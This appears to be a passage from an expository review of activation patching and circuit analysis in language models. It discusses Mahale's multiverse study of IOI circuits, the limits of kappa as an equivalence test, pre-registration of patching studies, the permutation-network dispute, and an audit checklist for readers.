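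Unlike Mahale, who kept the task fixed and changed the method, Bayat Makou and colleagues changed the words in the prompts and kept the main method fixed. Every circuit in their Pythia study could also do its task about as well as such circuits usually can, retaining at least 80% of the model's accuracy in the four larger models. The finding makes it plausible, but doesn't establish, that many of Mahale's circuits share a mechanism.

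Coarser descriptions can also be fairly stable when the method stays fixed, as Li and Subramani found for heads and MLPs. Ablating the parts shared by a task's single-prompt circuits could destroy almost all of a model's performance on that task.

Even if the circuits share a function and all work perfectly, the filings could still be arbitrary. If a model can do IOI through several overlapping routes, a filing that names one set of layers describes the route that a particular analysis happened to keep. Phantom specialization undermines the inference from different circuits to different mechanisms, but Mahale's practical warning about documentation still holds.

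### Source-level and edge-level evaluation

Source-level evaluation, a common way to test circuits, can completely hide differences between them. Suppose a head sends its output to thirty later components and the circuit contains only one of those connections. Edge-level evaluation keeps the clean signal on that connection and corrupts the other twenty-nine. Source-level evaluation keeps the clean signal on all thirty because the head belongs to the circuit.

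Bayat Makou and colleagues tested the edges shared by all five conditions at both edge level and source level. Accuracy was higher at source level in every model, by 22 points in Pythia-70M and by 85 points in Pythia-1.4B. In Pythia-1.4B, the shared edges alone reached about 12% at edge level and about 97% at source level, which is higher than the 88% that the complete circuits averaged at edge level.

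The 85 points are an extreme case, because the shared edges are a deliberately incomplete circuit. A circuit that already works at edge level has far less room to improve. The comparison still shows why a study that compares circuits found under different conditions should use edge-level evaluation. At source level, two sets of edges that start from the same components get the same score, whatever connections they contain.

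### Mahale's reply and the kappa of 0.015

Mahale anticipates the phantom specialization objection. If the 7,561 circuits were interchangeable, they should succeed and fail on the same prompts. Two circuits agreed on only 60.3% of prompts, in the sense that both were right or both were wrong. Cohen's kappa adjusts this for the agreement that two circuits would reach by chance. *MISHAP-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for models that process audio, gives the formula for yes-or-no judgments, which applies equally to right and wrong answers:

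$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected from the two accuracies alone. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. Mahale's overall kappa was 0.015, and the values for individual circuit sizes were between 0.016 and 0.047. Mahale concludes from this that the circuits aren't functionally interchangeable.

The overall figure again mixes circuits of all sizes, but here the breakdown by size gives nearly the same answer. The main problem is the limit on what kappa can detect at either end of the range.

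The least accurate circuits are right on 51% of prompts, which is about chance if being right means preferring the correct name to the other one. Two circuits with 51% accuracy would agree on 50% of prompts by chance, and Mahale's lowest observed agreement is 52%. Circuits that can't do the task have no shared method of doing it, but they could still agree for irrelevant reasons. Two circuits that always prefer the first name in the sentence would have a kappa of 1, while a circuit that prefers the first name and one that prefers the second would have a negative kappa. Over many pairs, such biases could cancel. A kappa near zero is therefore unsurprising for these circuits and isn't evidence about how GPT-2 performs IOI.

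The most accurate circuits are right on 95% of prompts, so their chance agreement is 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905. Agreement can therefore exceed chance by at most 9.5 points, and each point changes kappa by about 0.1. *BanTMedQA* (2026), a set of medical questions in Bangla, reports almost the same numbers. Two raters each approved 95% of the items and agreed on 90.4% of them, yet kappa was −0.011. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a study of legal texts, reports a kappa of −0.11 for one rating despite 78.6% exact agreement, and explains that small fluctuations change kappa a lot when one category dominates.

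Mahale's figures show this sensitivity. An accuracy of 0.95 and an agreement of 0.92 give a kappa of 0.16, well above the reported maximum of 0.047. But an accuracy of 0.954 and an agreement of 0.915 round to the same figures and give a kappa of 0.03. Over 1,000 prompts, two circuits would each fail on 50 prompts and share 10 of those failures in the first case, and would each fail on 46 and share 3 or 4 in the second.

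High accuracy doesn't force kappa down to zero, however. Two circuits that failed on exactly the same 5% of prompts would have a kappa of 1. The low value means that the large circuits mostly fail on different prompts, which rules out the strict version of the objection, that all the circuits behave identically.

A kappa of 0.015 between two circuits doesn't rule out a shared mechanism. On some prompts, GPT-2 small scores the right name only slightly above the wrong one, and leaving out different edges could reverse that order on different prompts. Two circuits with the same Name Movers and S-Inhibition Heads might then agree on more than 90% of prompts but share almost none of their failures. A useful control would be to test one circuit twice with different replacement prompts and compute kappa between the two sets of results. If that kappa were also close to zero, the 0.015 would be very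 weak evidence that the two circuits use different mechanisms.

Results from the Pythia models suggest this could happen. In the four larger models, two circuits gave the same verdict on 78–93% of examples, but kappa was near zero for circuits from the same band and between 0.15 and 0.27 for circuits from different bands. So circuits that *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* treats as functionally equivalent would also fail Mahale's test.

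This could count against either study, because kappa may be a poor test of equivalence or the Pythia circuits may be equivalent only in their average accuracy. Oddly, circuits from the same band agree less, after correction for chance, than circuits from different bands, possibly because each of a band's three datasets had its own test prompts. If the researchers compared each circuit's results on its own dataset, they matched up unrelated examples, and kappa would inevitably be near zero. The near-zero value therefore supports the objection less than it first appears to, and the values of 0.15 to 0.27 are higher than any Mahale found.

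### Would an analyst have accepted these circuits?

A multiverse should contain only results that a competent analyst could have reported. Mahale chose every setting from published work, but such settings can still produce circuits that few analysts would report, such as a ten-edge circuit that performs at chance. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* aimed for at least 85% of the model's performance, and Bayat Makou and colleagues looked for thresholds that retained at least 80% of the model's accuracy.

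Small circuits built by ranking edges are particularly likely to fail. When the researchers working on Pythia ranked edges with EAP-IG and kept as many as ACDC had, the circuits recovered only 2–15% of the four larger models' accuracy. Edges that score well individually don't necessarily form a working circuit. EAP-IG needed two to five times as many edges as ACDC, depending on the model, to recover even half of the accuracy.

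The largest circuits work, but their 5,000 to 10,000 edges are 15–31% of the model's edges, which is a lot for a circuit meant to explain one narrow behaviour. Together with the ten-edge circuits, they make up 69% of Mahale's sample.

Published circuits usually fall in between. Conmy and colleagues' edge-level version of the IOI circuit, for example, has 1,041 edges. Mahale's sample includes 928 specifications with 500, 1,000 or 2,000 edges, and pairs of equal-sized circuits in that range disagree 52% of the time. If most of these circuits perform well, 52% is a more convincing figure than 73.2% or 27.5%, because an analyst might really have reported them. Setting a minimum accuracy and recomputing the flip rate at each size would show how often the circuits that perform well disagree, without requiring new circuits.

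The same subset would allow a fairer test of whether the circuits share a function. An analyst could take two accurate circuits of equal size with conflicting statements, keep their shared edges, and add each circuit's remaining edges in turn. If both additions restored performance under both sets of settings, the circuits would be alternative ways to produce the same result. If each worked only under the settings that produced it, the two analyses would have found different things.

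### A criterion for filing

Mahale turns the analysis into a procedure that a company could follow before filing a claim about a model:

1. Declare the set of specifications, with a citation for each option.
2. Publish the code that turns a circuit into a statement. It must be deterministic, which excludes a language model.
3. Compute the modal share and the flip rate over the whole set.
4. File the claim only if the modal share is at least $1 - \alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the tolerance for disagreement.
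5. Report the modal share, the flip rate, how often each option failed to produce a statement, and a breakdown of every pooled figure by group.

With a tolerance of 5%, at least 95% of specifications would have to support the claim. Only 41.1% support the IOI statement, so it would need a tolerance of 59%.

Mahale presents the regulator's not having to decide which analytic choice is right as an advantage. But the regulator would still have to decide which choices are defensible, and a company could pass by declaring a narrow set of choices or by filing a vague statement, such as "The model relies on attention heads", that would presumably hold under any specification.

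A more serious problem is that the baseline's random circuits with 1,000 or more edges always lead to the same statement, so a claim based on them would have a modal share of 100% and pass at any tolerance. The criterion measures agreement between analyses, which can result from the model's architecture or from how the code sorts circuits into categories. A filing rule would also need a minimum standard for the circuit's performance and a comparison with random circuits of the same size. With those two additions, the procedure would be a reasonable way to show a regulator how much an interpretability claim depends on the analyst. The fifth step is valuable as it stands, because Mahale's own headline figures can't be interpreted without the breakdown by size.

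### One model, one task, one library

The results come from one model, one task and one piece of software. Mahale considers the choice of model the limitation most likely to change the flip rate, though the direction is hard to predict. A larger model has more layers and more possible sizes to disagree about, but its circuits might be easier to distinguish from noise.

The library also restricts the choices. For instance, the grid leaves out Li and Janson's optimal ablation because the library doesn't include it. The true flip rate across the field's methods could be lower than the measured one, because adding options that usually lead to the most common statement would lower it. Mahale is therefore wrong to infer that the true rate must be at least as high.

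Mahale has also planned a replication on Pythia-160M, one of the five models in the phantom specialization study. It uses a 924-cell grid with three random seeds instead of five, and Mahale specified in advance what would count as replication or refutation. Mahale had not run it when the study appeared, but promised to report the result in a revision whichever way it turns out. A second task has been designed but not run. The Pythia replication would test whether the instability extends beyond GPT-2 small, but not whether it depends on IOI. It would be more informative if Mahale reported the flip rate at each circuit size before the pooled figure.

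## Pre-registering and auditing a patching study

Mahale's plan for the Pythia-160M replication is an example of pre-registration. Before they see any results, researchers put on record a dated plan of what they will test, how they will test it and how they will interpret the outcome. Readers can then check which parts of the analysis the researchers planned in advance.

Pre-registration is routine in medicine, where the registry ClinicalTrials.gov opened in 2000 and now holds more than half a million entries. Psychologists adopted it more recently, in response to failed replications in their field. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, notes that pre-registered studies tend to report smaller effects and more null results. Less selective reporting would produce that pattern, but so would a difference between researchers. Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues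 point out in *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (2023) that those who choose to pre-register may be more careful anyway.

### What to fix in advance

Psychologists register a study before they collect data. A patching analyst already has the model, so the closest equivalent is to register before running the model on prompts reserved for the final test. The analyst can explore freely on other prompts first.

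Hofman and colleagues designed a two-part template for predictive modelling, where researchers train a model on some of their data and test it on the rest. Before training, they record the research question, the outcome to predict, the data, the metric and the baselines. Before testing, they record the finished model, whether they have already seen the test data, and any changes to the first part. In a patching study, the analyst would fill in the first part before patching anything and the second after exploring, once they have a particular head or layer to test.

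The sample below is for that second stage, and its pilot is invented. It tests whether the published results for head 8.6 of GPT-2 small, one of the S-Inhibition Heads in the IOI circuit, extend from the original 15 templates to new ones.

| Item | Registered entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | GPT-2 small needs head 8.6 to prefer the right name in IOI sentences, including sentences from new templates |
| Already seen | Published results for the original templates; a pilot on 3 new templates with two metrics (the test excludes these templates) |
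| Prompts | 1,000 prompts, 50 from each of 20 further templates, generated by the attached script |
| Corruption | ABC: three unrelated names in the same template, one token each |
| Direction | Noising |
| Metric | Logit difference between the two names in the clean prompt |
| Token positions | All |
| Layers | Head 8.6 alone, no window |
| Exclusions | Prompts on which the unpatched model prefers the wrong name; the paper will give their number and repeat the analysis with them included |
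| Threshold | An average drop of 0.5 in the logit difference, with a 95% confidence interval from resampling whole templates |
| Supports the claim | The whole interval lies above 0.5 |
| Counts against the claim | The whole interval lies below 0.5 |
| Leaves it undecided | The interval includes 0.5 |
| Exploratory | Denoising, other metrics, results for individual templates |

In earlier work with ABC corruption, noising this head lowered the logit difference by 1.21, so the effect could shrink by more than half and still pass the threshold. A threshold of 0.4 or 0.6 would be just as defensible, but registering one in advance stops the analyst from choosing 0.3 after measuring 0.4. The interval comes from resampling templates because fifty sentences with the same wording are not independent tests.

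The "already seen" entry follows Vaccaro's template, in which researchers report how many versions they tried during development. They can also register conditional rules, such as adding 500 tokens of context if accuracy in a pilot is below 20%. For factual recall, an analyst could register a plan to patch single layers first and to restore windows of five layers only if no single layer recovers 5% of the gap. The choice of window would still depend on the data, but readers could inspect the rule behind it.

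### Mahale's registration record

In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale saved a dated copy of the analysis plan in a public code repository and tagged it before the main run began. Hofman and colleagues had suggested this method because machine learning researchers already keep their code in such repositories. Mahale also drafted two abstracts in advance, one for each direction the results might take, so that neither could be written up as a surprise. Any change to the plan went into an append-only log, with the date and whether Mahale had already seen the affected result.

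The registered grid had 18,480 specifications. The published analysis had 15,840, because the objective that failed to run on IOI accounted for the other 2,640. An error in the library's code caused the failure. Mahale was testing the library as other analysts would find it, so reported the error without fixing it.

The plan contained three predictions with thresholds.

| Prediction | Result | Outcome |
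|---|---|---|
| The flip rate is above 20% | 73.2% | Confirmed |
| The flip rate is indistinguishable from that of random circuits | 73.2% against 67.7% | Rejected |
| The flip rate exceeds the circuits' disagreement on individual prompts by more than 10 points | 33.4 points | Supported |

The rejected prediction shows the benefit of registering most clearly, because without the dated plan Mahale could have dropped or reworded it. The confirmed prediction was a weak test, because differences in circuit size alone made a flip rate above 20% likely. The third prediction holds for the pooled data but fails at six of the ten circuit sizes.

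The breakdown by size was the most informative analysis in the paper, but it was not among the registered outcomes. Mahale printed it beside the registered figures. Pre-registration allows an analyst to add any analysis that seems useful, as long as readers can tell it from the planned ones.

### Two tests of the idea in machine learning

Hofman and colleagues watched six doctoral students use their template in 90-minute sessions. The students had to predict depression in teenagers from survey answers, with 12 possible outcome variables and 24 predictors. Several tried to leave options open, and the researchers had to remind them to commit to a variable or a way of handling missing answers. One student later preferred a different way of filling in missing answers but kept to the plan.

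The researchers then asked what the students would do if test accuracy was lower than expected. Three of the six described steps such as adjusting the model and retesting it on the same data, which would bias the result unless they disclosed it. The equivalent in a patching study is to rerun the reserved prompts with a second metric when the first gives a disappointing result.

The study can't establish that registration improves results, because it had six students and no comparison group, and it relied on answers to a hypothetical question. It is better evidence that the form reveals which choices are still undecided. It also suggests that researchers need more training than one session provides, since half the group planned to reuse the test data just after learning why they shouldn't.

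Bugaud, in *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks*, a paper for the 2026 ICML conference, proposes a stricter procedure called Predict-Intervene-Validate:

1. Register a prediction before generating any test data, then check it on models that played no part in finding the mechanism.
2. Intervene on the mechanism, with controls and with interventions of different strengths.
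3. Freeze every setting and test whether the claim still holds under different conditions.

Bugaud applied this to a mechanism in Elman networks, a simple kind of recurrent network. On 300 fresh models, the registered prediction reached an AUROC of 0.97 (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). All 393 interventions produced the expected break, and the claim held in all 160 tests at 12.5 times the original scale. The procedure can also reject claims, since 13 of the 15 candidate hypotheses failed their registered thresholds.

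Training hundreds of small recurrent networks is practical, but large language models take too much compute to train in such numbers. A claim specifically about GPT-2 small also can't be tested on fresh models. But an analyst could pre-register the claim that language models in general solve IOI with Name Movers, and test it on a model family that nobody has yet examined on that task.

### Objections and replies

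Much patching work is exploratory. An analyst often starts with a behaviour and no idea which heads produce it, so there is no claim to register. In *Exploring pre-registration for predictive modeling*, Jessica Hullman, one of Hofman's co-authors, describes a student in the study who realized that his earlier work on transformers would have been hard to register for this reason. The usual answer is to explore freely, label that work as exploratory and register only the confirmatory test. This takes little extra work in patching, because the analyst can set aside half of the templates before drawing the first heatmap, then use them to test whatever the other half suggests. The split should be by template, since two sentences that differ only in their names are nearly the same prompt.

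A timestamp also can't prove that the analyst hadn't already seen the results. Hullman concedes that "it's still an honor system", and patching is especially vulnerable because an analyst can run a full sweep in an afternoon, register the outcome as a prediction, and get exactly the same numbers again. This is harder if the test material doesn't exist yet at registration. The analyst could register the script that generates the prompts and take its random seed from a future lottery draw. That alone is weak protection if the templates are already known, because averages will hardly change when the same templates produce new sentences. Templates written by another group after registration, or a model released later, would be a much stronger safeguard.

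Vaccaro argues that registration is worthwhile even when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds, which some economists doubt. Cheap experiments make it easier to search for a wanted result, and shared code lets others rerun the final analysis without showing them what was tried before it. To show how much such a search could change a result, Vaccaro tested language models for anchoring, the tendency of an estimate to drift towards a number mentioned earlier. Across 2,430 specifications, the results ranged from strong anchoring to strong anchoring in reverse. The economists' objection is partly right for patching, because a sceptical reader with the code can try another metric in minutes, but few reviewers do, and the original analysts already know what they tried.

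The most serious objection is that a plan can lock in a poor choice. Before locking the plan, Mahale learned from a small trial that the rule for choosing circuit size discarded far more specifications for some metrics than for others, but kept the rule. In the full run, it discarded 0.3% of the specifications that used the comprehensiveness metric and 77.9% of those that used the sufficiency metric, so a metric meant to supply a quarter of the specifications made up 52% of those that remained. Disclosing the problem let readers allow for it but didn't correct the sample. Held-out prompts wouldn't have helped, because the rule would have had the same effect on them.

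### What registration adds to a multiverse

If Meng and colleagues had pre-registered Gaussian noise as the corruption, probability as the metric and windows of ten layers before tracing facts in GPT-2 XL, they would have made no choices after seeing the data, and the peak in the middle layers would very probably have appeared again on new facts. A multiverse analysis would have shown that the peak nearly disappears under token replacement, which pre-registration alone would not have revealed.

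A multiverse analysis can't show whether the analyst wrote the claim, or decided which layers count as "middle", after seeing the curve. It also can't reveal a study that someone ran but never published, whereas a public registration leaves a trace of one.

Pre-registration and multiverse analysis work best together. Vaccaro recommends registering the multiverse, with its full list of options and a rule for summarizing the results, as Mahale did. For a small study, a reasonable minimum is to register one main specification and two or three alternatives for the choices most likely to matter, usually the corruption and the metric.

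Even a registered multiverse analysis does little to distinguish between rival explanations that predict the same results. Two published accounts of one small network show how this can happen.

### Two explanations of the same network

*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) uses this dispute as its main argument that peer review isn't enough. The networks in the dispute take two permutations, or rearrangements, of five objects and have to output the permutation that results from doing one after the other. Five objects have 120 permutations, so there are only 14,400 possible input pairs. Researchers can check every pair, which they can never do with a language model's inputs.

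Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, concluded that the networks turn permutations into matrices and multiply them. If $\rho(a)$ and $\rho(b)$ are the matrices for the two inputs, the score for a possible answer $c$ is

$$\text{tr}\big(\rho(a)\,\rho(b)\,\rho(c)^{-1}\big)$$

The trace, tr, is the sum of the numbers on a matrix's diagonal. Here it is largest when the three matrices multiply to the identity, as they do when $c$ is the right answer. In the network that Chughtai and colleagues studied most closely, scores of this form for two kinds of matrix explained 84.8% of the variance in the logits. Deleting the main matrix product from the hidden layer raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55, which is higher than the loss from random guessing.

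Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, trained networks of the same design and found no sign of matrix multiplication, except in a trivial case where the matrices are single numbers. In their account, a typical neuron tests where the combined permutation moves one object, such as whether it moves object 1 to place 5. It does so only if one permutation moves the object from place 1 to some place $k$ and the other moves it from $k$ to 5. The neuron adds two numbers, one for each permutation, which cancel exactly when the two values of $k$ match. If $k$ is 2 for both, the sum is 2 + (−2) = 0. Twenty-five such tests, one for each object and place, are enough to identify the answer. The sets of permutations that a neuron treats alike are called cosets.

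Stander and colleagues argued that most of the earlier evidence also fitted their account. A network that counts how many cosets two permutations share would produce logits that correlate with the trace formula without multiplying matrices. They also intervened on 128 networks, where flipping the sign of one input's contribution cut accuracy from nearly 100% to 0% and flipping both left it at 100%, as the coset account predicts.

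*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) found that both teams had described real properties of individual neurons but not how the neurons work together. The matrices permute a small set of vectors, and each neuron handles one pair of vectors from that set. Such a neuron has both properties that the earlier teams reported. The new account also explains why the networks in the first paper learned one kind of four-dimensional matrix much more often than another. The smallest suitable set has 5 vectors for the more common kind and 10 for the other, so a complete circuit needs 25 neurons for the former and 100 for the latter.

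To test the explanations, Wu and colleagues wrote programs that use each one to guarantee a minimum accuracy for a network without trying every input. The better the explanation captures the network, the higher the guarantee can be. Using their own explanation, they could guarantee at least 95% accuracy for 45 of 100 networks, in about a third of the time that checking every input took. Using the coset explanation, the guarantee was 0% for all 100.

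That 0% does not count strongly against the coset account, because Wu and colleagues had to write the coset program themselves and assume the worst wherever the account left something open. They say that a poor guarantee is not strong evidence against an explanation. They also claim to understand only about half of the networks, so the reconciliation is incomplete.

Wu and colleagues repeated the interventions on a network for which the coset account could not be true, and the results pointed in the same direction. An intervention supports an explanation only if rival explanations predict a different outcome. In the registration, the analyst could therefore name the leading rival and state what it predicts. For a claim about a Name Mover Head, the analyst might describe a result that would occur if the head copied names but not if it merely made all names more likely.

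### Continuous auditing

The third of these papers came out 20 months after the first. Lan and colleagues blame the delay in agreement on inconsistent methods. Wu and colleagues put more weight on what each explanation left out, so shared standards alone might not have led to agreement sooner.

Lan and colleagues propose that the field keep reviewing papers after publication. Researchers would post successful and failed replications, partial results and criticisms on a shared platform, attached to the specific claims they concern. Much of this material already exists but is easy to miss, such as a forum comment in which a researcher retested the IOI circuit with a different method and recovered only a fraction of the original logit difference. The community would turn recurring lessons into guidelines, and anyone could propose revisions. Software, possibly with AI agents, would trace each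 claim to the results it depends on and alert readers when one of those results fails.

The paper includes an invented audit of a medical model that flags possible heart attacks. The auditors approve the prompts, the corruption and the baselines, and reproduce the main plots, but then find that the researchers measured only the probability of the label "urgent". When the auditors switch to the logit difference between "urgent" and "non-urgent", several supposedly important components have almost no effect or a negative one, so the central claim fails. The verdict is fair because the model chooses between two labels, and the logit difference determines which one it outputs. For a less clear-cut task, disagreement between two metrics would be a reason to investigate before rejecting the claim.

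No one has tried the platform yet, and Lan and colleagues acknowledge that it depends on users they still need to recruit. They also warn that a study can pass a checklist and still be wrong. The case for publishing reruns is stronger than the case for any particular platform, because much of the best evidence about patching methods comes from researchers who retested other people's circuits.

### A checklist for readers

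This checklist adapts Lan and colleagues' ten audit steps for activation patching and adds points from studies of individual analyst choices. A reader can answer most of its questions from the paper being audited alone.

| Question | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|
| Does the claim match the direction of patching? | The researchers write that the model "needs" a head but ran only denoising |
| What exactly differs between the clean and corrupted prompts? | There are no complete prompt pairs, or the claim covers the whole task when the corruption changes one property |
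| How large was the gap between the clean and corrupted runs? | The results appear only as percentages, which a small gap can inflate |
| Do other metrics pick out the same components? | Probability is the only metric, especially if it starts near zero |
| Did the patch cover what the claim names? | A claim about one layer rests on a ten-layer window, or a learned direction has no whole-activation patch beside it |
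| What did the researchers try before choosing these settings? | There is no registration, no account of pilot runs and no reason for the threshold |
| Did they confirm the result on new templates or models? | The same prompts served for discovery and for confirmation |
| Does the conclusion survive another defensible corruption? | Every robustness check varies something minor, such as the random seed |
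| What do placebo patches, random circuits or untrained models give? | There is no baseline |
| If the result is a circuit, how large, faithful and stable is it? | A faithfulness score appears without the ablation method or the number of edges |
| What would a rival explanation have predicted? | Both explanations predict the reported outcome |
| Could someone else rerun the study? | The code, prompts or exact model version are missing |
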